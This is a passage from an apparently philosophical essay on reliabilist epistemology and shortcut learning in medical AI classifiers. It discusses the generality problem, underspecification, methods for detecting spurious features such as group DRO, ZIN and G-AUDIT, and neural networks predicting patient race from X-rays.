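Statisticians have a similar difficulty, the reference class problem, whenever they apply figures about a group to one member of it. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with the case of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and the court needed to estimate how much he had carried in total. The court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, but a higher court threw out that judgment for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used data from 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. But Shonubi was also a smuggler in general, an airline passenger and a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using each of these groups would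 have produced a different estimate.

Hans Reichenbach's 1949 rule was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. One trouble is that classes can't always be ranked by narrowness. For example, neither "men who weigh more than 80 kilograms" nor "men with dark hair" is narrower than the other. In 1971 Wesley Salmon suggested dividing a class by every factor that affects the outcome and by no others, then using the broadest class that can't be divided further.

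Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can overcome the problem in some settings. They can learn from very many features at once, which amounts to using a very narrow class, and still predict new cases well. This may be a good account of how a network arrives at its prediction, but it doesn't help a doctor decide how far to trust the network, because the doctor still has to ask which of its past cases resemble the next patient. It also doesn't protect against shortcuts. In the X-rays from A and B, the marker raises the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 90%, so under Salmon's rule the network should use it.

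### Types that collapse into truth

James Beebe adapted Salmon's rule to reliabilism in 2004. He begins with processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. He then divides them by any factor $C$ that changes the probability of a true belief, so that for a type $T$

$$P(\text{true} \mid T \,\&\, C) \neq P(\text{true} \mid T).$$

The relevant type is the broadest one that can't be divided further by any factor that affects how often the process gets things right. For vision, the type includes good light and a short distance, because lighting and distance affect how often people see correctly. It doesn't include the day of the week, which presumably has no effect.

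This works well at first for the classifier. It is right 90% of the time at A and 10% at C, so the hospital becomes part of the type, and a doctor at C can't claim the success rate at A. But at A the classifier is right about every ill patient and no healthy one, so we have to divide the type again by whether the patient is ill. The doctor's belief about the ill woman then comes from a 100% reliable process, and the same doctor's belief about a healthy patient comes from a 0% reliable one.

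Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this always happens. Suppose Beebe's rule selects type $T$ for a true belief. Let $T^+$ be the part of $T$ that produces true beliefs, so that $P(\text{true} \mid T^+) = 1$. If $T$ were less than perfectly reliable, belonging to $T^+$ would change the probability of a true belief, and the rule would require dividing $T$ further. So $T$ must be perfectly reliable. By the same reasoning, the type selected for any false belief produces only false beliefs. Whenever the rule selects a type, then, a belief is justified exactly when it is true, so a lucky guess is as justified as an expert's correct judgment.

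They also tested several repairs. One is to count only factors that move a process across the line between reliable and unreliable, but $T^+$ always lifts an unreliable type over that line. Another is to ignore changes in reliability smaller than some threshold below 50 percentage points. This also fails, because if $T$ is right at most half the time, its true part is at least 50 points more reliable, and if $T$ is right more than half the time, its false part is more than 50 points less reliable.

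A better repair restores a condition that Salmon had included and Beebe left out. Nobody may define a class by the outcome itself, which rules out $T^+$. But Dutant and Olsson point out that other factors have nearly the same effect. Suppose Smith carelessly calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She will be right much more often when there are maples nearby, and the condition allows the class "near some maples" because it doesn't mention whether her belief is true. Her careless belief would then count as reliable.

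A high fever could have a similar effect in the hospital. Patients at A with a fever are probably more likely than the others to have pneumonia, so the classifier would be more reliable for them, even though it can't detect a fever and the doctor may not have taken the patient's temperature. Dutant and Olsson conclude that Beebe's rule in effect measures how probable a particular belief is, given everything that affects whether it is true. A belief can be very probable in this sense and still be badly formed.

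### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons uses psychology to decide which beliefs come from the same process. Two beliefs do if the mind follows the same steps to reach them, and if the same background conditions affect those steps to the same degree. He calls the steps the algorithm and the conditions the parameters. Recognising a whole word and sounding out its letters, for example, are different algorithms for reading aloud. Attention, drunkenness and the contrast of the image on the retina are parameters, because there are psychological laws about how they affect thinking. There is no such law about whether the conclusion will be true, so truth isn't a parameter, and Lyons's types don't separate beliefs merely because some are true and others false.

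For the same reason, he won't separate the cases a process gets right from those it gets wrong. He may have to count all of somebody's bird identifications as equally justified if they come from one procedure, even if that procedure works better for some species than for others. He defends this with the example of a person who multiplies numbers by adding them. This person gets 2 × 2 right but clearly isn't justified in believing the answer.

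It is harder to say what the process is when a doctor reads a classifier's output. Lyons considers the view that belief-forming processes happen entirely inside the believer's head, though his theory doesn't require it. On that view, the process would be something like reading a word on a screen and accepting it, which doctors also do with blood tests and patients' records. One bad classifier would hardly change how often that process leads to true beliefs, so a doctor at C would be justified in believing a program that is wrong nine times in ten. To avoid this conclusion, a reliabilist has to count the classifier's own steps as part of the process.

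In that case the model uses a single process at all four hospitals, which is to check for the marker and output "pneumonia" if it is there. Lyons deliberately leaves open where this process has to be reliable, because he considers that a separate problem about environments. He compares the question to asking whether a process is reliable if it works beside some rocks and stops working a few feet away.

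The two problems are hard to separate for a classifier. If the X-rays from C and D are just more inputs to the same process, like other numbers to multiply, then the marker rule's success at A is like getting 2 × 2 right. If C and D are different environments, the rule may be reliable at A and unreliable elsewhere. Lyons's theory doesn't settle which description is correct.

### Similar inputs and similar outputs

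In 2023, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman examined which cases count, using machine learning as his main example. If all possible inputs count, he argues, hardly any model is reliable. When researchers showed an image classifier vehicles in unusual positions, it got 97% of the possible poses wrong and mistook an overturned fire truck for a bobsled. Yet people can surely use such programs to form justified beliefs in situations where the programs work well. So a process must only need to be reliable over some smaller range of cases.

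One option is to measure reliability over normal circumstances, but Buijsman doubts that anyone can define these well enough for a classifier. The training pictures may leave out normal cases, and the designers may have expected the program to do more or less than it can. His example is software that classified people's gender from photographs of their faces. It was about 99% accurate for white men and 65.3% accurate for the group with the lowest accuracy. All of these faces are normal, yet Buijsman thinks a person could be justified in believing the program's classification of a white man but not of someone from the other group.

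He therefore proposes two limits on the range. One is similarity of content. To judge the output "pneumonia", we should count every case in which the classifier outputs "pneumonia" or should have done so. Across A and B, these are A's 1,000 patients and the 100 patients at B whose pneumonia it missed. The classifier is right in 900 of these 1,100 cases, or 82%.

The other limit is similarity of input. Here Buijsman mentions the distance measures that computer scientists use. One of them adds up the differences between two inputs $x$ and $x'$, feature by feature:

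$$\text{dist}(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{m_k},$$

where $m_k$ is how much feature $k$ typically varies. Dividing by $m_k$ prevents a small difference in income, say, from swamping a large difference in age. Buijsman would count only plausible changes, so a face with a third eye is out. As Grote and colleagues explain, he also wants the range to be large enough for the process's success not to be an accident.

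He tests this against a pair of cases that David Henderson and Terence Horgan published in 2006. They imagine a district full of fake barns, like the one Henry drove through, except that all the real barns, and no other buildings, happen to be yellow. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and it was yellow. She now takes every yellow building for a barn, and in this district she is always right. Athena has long experience of barns, but the fakes often fool her. Henderson and Horgan think that Athena's beliefs are justified and Fortuna's aren't. They conclude that to justify beliefs, a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible worlds, not just in one place.

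Buijsman thinks this asks too much, and follows Graham's reply in *Against transglobal reliabilism* (2014). Some birds recognise their mates by beak colour, which works well where they live but would fail in many other possible worlds. On this view, the problem with Fortuna is that she succeeds by accident. Buijsman adds that painting a barn another colour is a fairly small change, so the range of cases should include barns of other colours, which Fortuna would miss.

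In Athena's case, the range depends on how similar the buildings are, not how near they are, so real barns in other districts count in her favour. If the fakes were widespread and varied enough to fill the whole range, Buijsman accepts that Athena's beliefs would no longer be justified, though she wouldn't be to blame.

The marker classifier closely resembles Fortuna, with the marker in place of the yellow paint. But its success at A and B isn't an accident in Buijsman's sense. He says that a process succeeds non-accidentally when something has adjusted it to its surroundings, as training does for a program, and training fitted the classifier to A's markers. (He leaves a full account of accidental success for later work.) So his theory can count against the classifier only if X-rays without markers are similar enough to belong in the range.

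### Does a missing marker make an X-ray different?

Buijsman would measure the classifier's reliability for the ill woman at A on X-rays similar to hers. If they all have markers, as A's do, the classifier is right 90% of the time. If we instead count each of A's X-rays twice, once with its marker and once without, the classifier is right about exactly one of the two versions, so its accuracy is 50%. Buijsman's limit on content removes the healthy patients whom the classifier correctly clears, which lowers this figure to 47%. Whether her doctor's belief is justified therefore depends on whether an X-ray without its marker still counts as similar to hers.

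The distance formula can't tell us which population to use, because we have to choose one before we can calculate a distance. Suppose we treat the marker as a single feature. If we work out its typical variation from A's X-rays alone, the result is zero, because they all have a marker, and removing one would be an infinitely large change. If we use the X-rays from A and B together, half of which have markers, the typical variation is 0.5, and removing a marker adds only 2 to the distance.

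Buijsman's restriction to plausible changes has a similar problem. He discusses young birds that recognise their parents by a red spot on the beak, and says we shouldn't test them with spots of another colour because red is precisely what they use. By that reasoning, we shouldn't test the classifier without markers or Fortuna without yellow, since those are precisely what they use, and every other shortcut would be exempt from testing too. He also argues that parents with green spots aren't plausible, which is a better reason. But barns that aren't yellow certainly are plausible, and so are X-rays without markers, though not at A.

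A radiologist would easily judge two X-rays of the same lungs to be similar, with or without a metal marker in the corner, because doctors know why lungs bear on pneumonia and markers don't. If reliabilists need that knowledge to decide which cases count, they have brought explanation into their theory of reliability. That would be a serious concession, because part of the appeal of reliabilism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it can explain justification without relying on other epistemic notions such as evidence or knowledge.

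The generality problem is also a practical one. Grote and colleagues note that people often know too little about the causes involved to tell whether using a particular pattern will make a model more reliable or less. Markers are an easy case, but it is much less obvious whether two X-rays are similar when one patient's shoulders are higher than the other's.

### Counting the cases that come up

I think the reliabilist's best reply is to count the X-rays the doctor is going to see, rather than ask which X-rays are similar. A doctor at A will see A's patients, who all have markers, and the classifier will be right about 90% of them. At C the figure is 10%, and at D it is 70%. We can count these cases without deciding whether markers matter. The range of cases will be vague at the edges, since it isn't clear whether to include patients the doctor might see next year, but Conee and Feldman allow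 a solution to be vague where justification itself is vague.

A reliabilist who gives this reply and counts only the cases that come up has to say that a doctor at A is justified in believing the classifier, even though it gives every patient there the same answer. That is easier to accept if the doctor knows that 90% of A's patients are ill than if the doctor believes that the classifier has found something in the woman's lungs.

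A reliabilist could instead keep similarity in the theory but deny that doctors need to know anything about it. The classifier's reliability could depend on whether markers matter to pneumonia even if the doctor has no idea whether they do, just as a person's eyesight can depend on the shape of a lens they have never thought about. Explanationists claim that the doctor must know what the classifier responds to, but the generality problem doesn't show that. On this view, explanation would enter the theory only as a fact about the world that helps determine how reliable the classifier is.

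Some reliabilists want similarity to be flexible. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) proposes this as a way to handle defeaters, such as a doctor's discovery of the marker. It may well help with those, but the more flexible similarity is, the easier it is to choose the cases that give the verdict one wanted, which was Conee and Feldman's worry.

Explanationists have to deal with the generality problem too. Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of it, because people sometimes defend a belief by saying they formed it reliably, and they then have to say why that description of the process is the relevant one. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, holds that some theories avoid it. But explanationists also want a good test record, so they have to say which cases belong in it.

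Even if the reliabilist is right that the doctor needn't know which cases count, whoever tests the classifier has to choose which cases to test it on. A tester who knows about the marker can score A and B separately, swap the markers, or look for a hospital like D, but one who hasn't noticed it will probably pool the X-rays and report 90%.

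## Can testing find a shortcut that nobody has suspected?

If a tester has to notice a shortcut before testing for it, explanationists have an argument against people who say that doctors need better tests of a model, not insight into it:

1. A held-out test can't tell a shortcut from the intended rule. That takes a targeted test, which changes one feature and keeps the others the same.
2. To choose the feature, the tester needs a hypothesis about what the model uses.
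3. So better testing relies on the insight into the model that it was meant to replace.

Many good tests check for a shortcut that someone already suspects. Pfungst put blinkers on Hans because he suspected that the horse was watching someone. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports a test by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang, who gave teams of language models the same emergency cases twice, once with the word "Black" added to the description of the patient. The added word made the teams treat the case as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and made no difference in the other three. The researchers had an obvious reason to try that word because people have long worried about race in medicine, whereas hardly anyone was worrying about metal markers.

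### Equal scores, different models

The claim about held-out tests is the best supported part of the argument. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that have nearly equal held-out scores but may behave differently on other data.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. If $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious, early cases grow at a daily rate of about

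$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

We can estimate only the difference $\beta - 1/D$, which is the growth rate, from early case counts. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%.

Neural networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's held-out score barely predicted its score on the pixelated copies.

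They found something similar in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera didn't easily explain the difference.

Seeds can also affect how far a model relies on a shortcut. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed well with people's ratings (correlations between 0.87 and 0.90). To check for a gender shortcut, they had each version rate how similar sentences such as "a doctor is walking" were to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". The difference between the two ratings correlated fairly strongly with the real share of women in each profession in some versions (0.7), and only weakly in others (0.3). The more accurate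 versions were not much more likely to use the shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified cases from ones in which using a shortcut improves the held-out score. If a dermatologist's ink marks reflect information that isn't in the photograph, a model that ignores the ink will get a lower held-out score. In an underspecified case, a model that avoids the shortcut could score just as well as one that uses it, so the developer can't use the score to tell them apart.

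Testing is harder when two copies of a system differ in how much they rely on a shortcut, because results from one copy may not apply to the other. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a system will pass another. In a study of 100 BERT models, results on tests for different weaknesses in sentence understanding were, for the most part, only weakly related to each other.

### Training against a known shortcut

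Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a shortcut, but the standard methods require them to know what the shortcut is.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. Most birds got a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly overall, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

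Ordinary training minimises a network's average error. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error in whichever group $g$ has the most:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's internal numbers, $P_g$ for the pictures in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the penalty when the network misjudges a picture $x$ with label $y$. This method had mixed results on its own, because a large network can learn to fit every training picture, leaving no errors to reduce in any group. When the researchers also stopped training early, accuracy in the worst group rose to 86.0%.

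Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, in this case whether the bird is on land or water. Sagawa and colleagues chose those groups because they already knew that classifiers often rely on backgrounds.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to avoid most of this labelling. They trained one network briefly, then trained a second with extra weight on the training pictures the first got wrong. If the first network has learned the shortcut, many of its errors should be on pictures where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO.

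But developers still have to decide how long to train the first network and how much extra weight to give its errors. Liu and colleagues made these choices using a smaller set of pictures that had group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, the worst-group score fell to 62.5%, lower than that of ordinary training tuned with the labels. For Waterbirds, 119 labeled pictures were enough, but somebody had to know to label the background. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right groups may be difficult in real applications.

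### What nobody can learn from pooled data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that doing without group labels is impossible in general if a method has only inputs and labels to work with.

They consider data pooled from several environments, such as hospitals, with no record of which example came from where. A feature is invariant if its relationship to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if the relationship can change. (Strictly, they count only direct causes of the label as invariant, which would exclude cloudy patches in the lungs. The difficulty with pooled data doesn't depend on that.)

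In their example there are two yes-or-no features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two environments of equal size. In the pooled data, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time. There are at least two ways this could have come about:

| | $X_1$ matches the label | $X_2$ matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ is invariant | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
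| $X_2$ is invariant | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

Both possibilities produce identical pooled data, including how often the two features are right or wrong together, so no analysis of those data can determine which feature will keep working in a third environment.

Their theorem generalizes the example. Suppose a learner has only input-label pairs pooled from several environments, and the spurious features and the label occur together with nonzero probability. Then there is always another process that would have produced the same data but has different invariant features, including at least one that is actually spurious.

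Lin and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits printed in two colours. An existing method designed to infer the environments without labels scored 67.2% on new data when shape was the invariant feature, but only 17.8% when colour was. A method that received the environment labels scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases.

Developers therefore need some additional information $Z$ about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains after learning $X$, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a way of using $Z$ to sort the examples into groups. Lin and colleagues' own method requires that

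$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{and} \quad H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0.$$

The equation on the left must hold for every way of sorting the examples into groups. It means that once we know the invariant features $X_v$, the group gives us no more information about the label. The inequality on the right means that for each spurious feature $X_s$, at least one way of sorting makes a difference. In a simplified setting, and with some further assumptions, the method provably finds the invariant features if both conditions hold and can fail if either doesn't.

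This method could not find the marker at A and B from the hospitals' names alone, because anyone who knows whether an X-ray has a marker learns nothing more about pneumonia from the hospital's name. Adding hospital C, where the X-rays also have markers but pneumonia is rare, makes the name informative. If the lungs are enough to determine the diagnosis, both conditions now hold. The developer needs X-rays from a hospital where the marker means something different, but doesn't need to know that the marker exists.

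In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was associated with gender. Ordinary training scored 47.6% in the worst case. Their method scored 67.3% without any labels for gender, using seven other facts about each picture, such as whether the person was young or had blond hair. With only one of these facts, it did no better than ordinary training. So the extra information must be related to the shortcut but doesn't have to identify it.

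### A shortcut that works wherever anyone can test

Testing at more hospitals won't reveal a shortcut that works the same way at all of them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) compares this situation with an easier one.

The easier case is DeGrave and colleagues' Covid-19 study, in which the laterality markers stopped predicting the disease at new hospitals. Testing the model at those hospitals would have exposed the problem even if nobody had thought about markers.

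For the harder situation, Oh and Jin suppose that the patient's position goes with the diagnosis in every population anyone can test. One model responds to disease in the lungs and another responds to position. Both give the same output for every available patient, so no calculation from their test records can tell them apart. If testers add a population where position doesn't go with disease, they are back in the easier situation. If the two still go together in the new population, the added tests don't help distinguish the models.

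A single patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would show whether the model relies on signs of disease or on position. By assumption no such patient turns up, so testers have to create or seek out a case that separates the two. They could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the position, or find a ward that positions every patient in the same way. Oh and Jin point out that either choice requires outside knowledge, of what the disease looks like or of where the link between position and illness is likely to fail.

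This reasoning is sound, but it makes the very strong assumption that a patient's position always matches whether they are ill. Only then would the two models have identical records. In DeGrave and colleagues' data, position and disease were only associated, so some ill patients would have been positioned like healthy ones. A tester can score the model on such patients if someone has recorded their position.

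If position and disease go together in every patient a doctor will see, the model is reliable for that doctor. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be enough to justify believing a prediction, but they deny that a reliable model, even with an accurate explanation of what it does, can show how the disease works. The danger for a doctor is that next year's patients may differ from any that testers can examine now. For instance, the hospital might start X-raying everybody in the same position.

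### Tests that don't name a feature

External tests, which use data from a different source, are good evidence that testers can find a shortcut without a hypothesis about the model. D'Amour and colleagues describe them as one of three kinds of test that go beyond a held-out score. The other two are scoring a model separately on different groups and changing one thing about an input to compare the outputs, and both require someone to name a feature first. A team that took the marker classifier to hospital C would find that it was usually wrong, and that would be enough to stop doctors there from using it.

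But if the team happened to pick another pair of hospitals like A and B, the classifier would score 90% again. A low score also doesn't identify the cause, so the team might not know which other hospitals to worry about.

D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest another test that doesn't require anyone to name a suspected feature. Pairs of their identically trained networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. A hospital could run several separately trained copies of a classifier on its own unlabelled X-rays and treat unusually frequent disagreement as a warning. This would miss a shortcut that all the copies had learned, and they could well all learn to rely on a marker that is easy to detect.

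Researchers can also test whether a model can predict something that the image shouldn't reveal. In a study led by Dartmouth Health, AI seemed able to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. Since knees don't show this, the model must have been using some other information in the images. Such a result is a good reason to distrust a dataset, but it doesn't show what that information is or whether a model trained for a more sensible task would use it.

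### Searching through the errors

Another reply is that a computer can first look for patterns in a model's errors, and people can form their hypothesis afterwards. Liu and colleagues mention methods that sort examples into clusters or search for groups with unusually many errors. Their own list of misclassified training pictures is a simple version of this.

On Waterbirds, that list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, even though the method had no labels for the backgrounds. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data, so someone who looked through the list might well notice them. But about half of the pictures on it were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind were fairly rare.

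The exceptions were harder to find in MultiNLI, the collection of paired sentences, where the shortcut was to treat words like "never" as a sign of contradiction. The group with the lowest accuracy made up only 2.2% of the errors, compared with 1.0% of the training data, so a person reading the errors could easily miss the pattern.

A search like this can work only if the shortcut sometimes fails in the existing data. The marker classifier makes 200 errors at A and B, on 100 healthy patients with a marker and 100 ill patients without one. A search could group these errors, and an attentive person might then see what separates them. But if every patient at A were ill and every patient at B healthy, the classifier would make no errors, and the search would have nothing to group. The early Covid-19 datasets had this problem.

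So a tester can use an error search to find a shortcut without suspecting the feature in advance, but the data must still include some cases where the feature appears without its usual label, or the label without the feature.

### Auditing the data before there is a model

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues look for possible shortcuts in the dataset itself. Their tool, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. For each recorded fact about the examples, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, G-AUDIT measures two things.

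One is utility, or how much the fact reveals about the label. If $A$ is the fact and $Y$ the label, this is

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

adjusted for the number of possible values. The other is detectability, or how well a network can work out the fact from the image or text. A fact that is high on both is a possible shortcut. For the X-rays from A and B, the name of the hospital would have a utility of about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, and the marker would make it perfectly detectable. The audit would therefore flag the hospital even if nobody had recorded which X-rays had markers.

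Drenkow and colleagues tried the tool on a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions:

| Recorded fact | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height and width of an image can indicate which camera or clinic it came from, though they have nothing to do with cancer. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still recover the original sizes quite well. A developer who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three most likely shortcuts.

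In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, who worked on the tool, gives the example of a dataset that combined photographs from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The two clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often put a ruler in the picture to track tumour growth. A model could therefore learn to associate rulers with cancer.

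The utilities in the table look small, so Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much harm such a shortcut could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative as the real fact, trained a model, and tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2. The test was a deliberate worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its meaning was completely reversed.

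The tool also works on text and tables. In a collection of medical notes that researchers had labelled for stigmatising language, the doctor's specialty was more likely to be a shortcut than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive care records, the facts that were easy to detect included whether the patient's temperature was missing and whether the patient was on a ventilator. Being on a ventilator may be a good reason to predict a higher risk of death. Drenkow and colleagues call the tool's results hypotheses and say that people with medical knowledge still have to decide which of the flagged facts are flaws.

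The G-AUDIT paper also says that the tool would have automatically found shortcuts that earlier researchers discovered by inspecting images, such as chest drains. But it could find the drains only if the dataset recorded which patients had one. G-AUDIT can rank a long list of possible shortcuts much faster than a person can, but the list includes only what the dataset already records.

Even so, the audit is a strong argument against the conclusion that testing relies on knowing how the model works, because developers can run it before they have trained a model.

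### Suspecting the hospital instead of the model

A tester's hypothesis can also be about the data rather than the model. Someone who has never heard of the marker may still know that the X-rays came from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. That is reason enough to score the classifier on each hospital's X-rays separately, which would expose the problem.

Questions like this are fairly easy to ask of any dataset. Where did the positive and negative examples come from? Did the same people label them, with the same equipment and in the same years? These questions are most useful for finding what *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls sampling-induced shortcuts, which arise from how someone collected the data. They are less useful when the association exists in the world, as it does between a collapsed lung and a chest drain. To suspect the drain,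 a tester has to know how doctors treat a collapsed lung, but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

The argument also equates having a hypothesis with having insight into the model. A tester can suspect ten features, be wrong about nine and still find the shortcut, much as Pfungst was ready to test Hans's senses one by one. The tester gains insight when a test succeeds and doesn't need it beforehand.

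None of these replies refutes a weaker version of the argument, that passing any number of tests is reassuring only if the tester is right about which differences between patients or hospitals could matter. Lin and colleagues' theorem supports this version, and so does Oh and Jin's example of a shortcut that works wherever anyone can test. A reliabilist who expects testing to work without any background knowledge is therefore mistaken. But the tester is the one who needs this knowledge, and it can be about cameras, hospitals and medical practice. Explanationists make a much stronger demand, that the doctor know what the model responds to.

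Testers can sometimes detect a shortcut without knowing exactly which cues the model uses. Zech and colleagues could only guess which traces in an X-ray identified the hospital, but they still showed that their pneumonia classifier's score on pooled data was misleading.

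## Signals clinicians cannot see: patient race in medical images

Ordinary neural networks can predict a patient's race from many kinds of medical image, sometimes almost perfectly. A tester who knows how hospitals work might think to check whether a model relies on markers, scanners or chest drains. But no one would have thought to check for race by looking at X-rays, because radiologists generally assume that an X-ray doesn't show it.

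*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that classifiers were more likely to label ill people as healthy if they belonged to groups that medicine has historically served badly. The classifiers received only the X-rays, so researchers had a reason to check whether X-rays reveal a patient's race, which might explain part of the difference.

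### Predicting race from scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than biological category. Their three chest X-ray collections, from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The networks had to tell Asian, Black and White patients apart on chest X-rays, and only Black from White on the other images.

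| Images | AUC on held-out images | AUC on images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

On chest X-rays, these networks lost less performance at a new hospital than Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifiers did. A quirk of one hospital therefore can't fully explain the results, but a practice common to American hospitals could contribute, since all the hospitals were in the United States. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays from another institution. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this low score resulted from how that group trained its network.

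The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing, and a patient's list of diagnoses reached 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65. On mammograms, breast density and age reached 0.61. The networks also predicted race about as well for patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

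Bone was a plausible suspect because Black patients have denser bones on average. The researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60%, which hides most of the difference between bone and other bright areas, and the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. (They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.)

One result suggests that disease may matter more than the other tests indicate. A model trained on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases predicted race with an AUC of only 0.75, a figure the paper reports without discussion. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for some of the drop. The other tests also examined possible explanations mostly one at a time, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that a network might combine many weak cues.

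Degrading the images had surprisingly little effect on the networks' performance. When the researchers removed fine detail, the networks did well until the images were badly blurred. When they removed the large shapes and kept the fine detail, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72.

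The signal is spread widely but unevenly across the image. An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports results for X-rays divided into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that received only one of the top three squares scored 0.87 or 0.88, while one that received only the bottom middle square scored 0.60.

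### What radiologists can do with the same images

Gichoya and colleagues describe a widely held but tacit belief that radiologists would find it almost impossible to tell a patient's race from medical images. They didn't ask any radiologists to try.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a general-purpose model with three radiologists at labelling the sex, age and race of the patients in 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists had more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, but the model did better. They had no practice at the task, whereas the researchers had trained the model's prediction layer on labelled examples. The comparison is therefore good evidence that radiologists don't already see race in X-rays, but weaker evidence that they couldn't learn to from a few thousand labelled X-rays.

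### Encoding race and using it

The main worry is that even classifiers trained only to diagnose disease may learn cues to race. Banerjee and colleagues took such a classifier, kept its weights fixed, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The modified classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The researchers concluded that disease classifiers probably learn cues to race and use them in their diagnoses.

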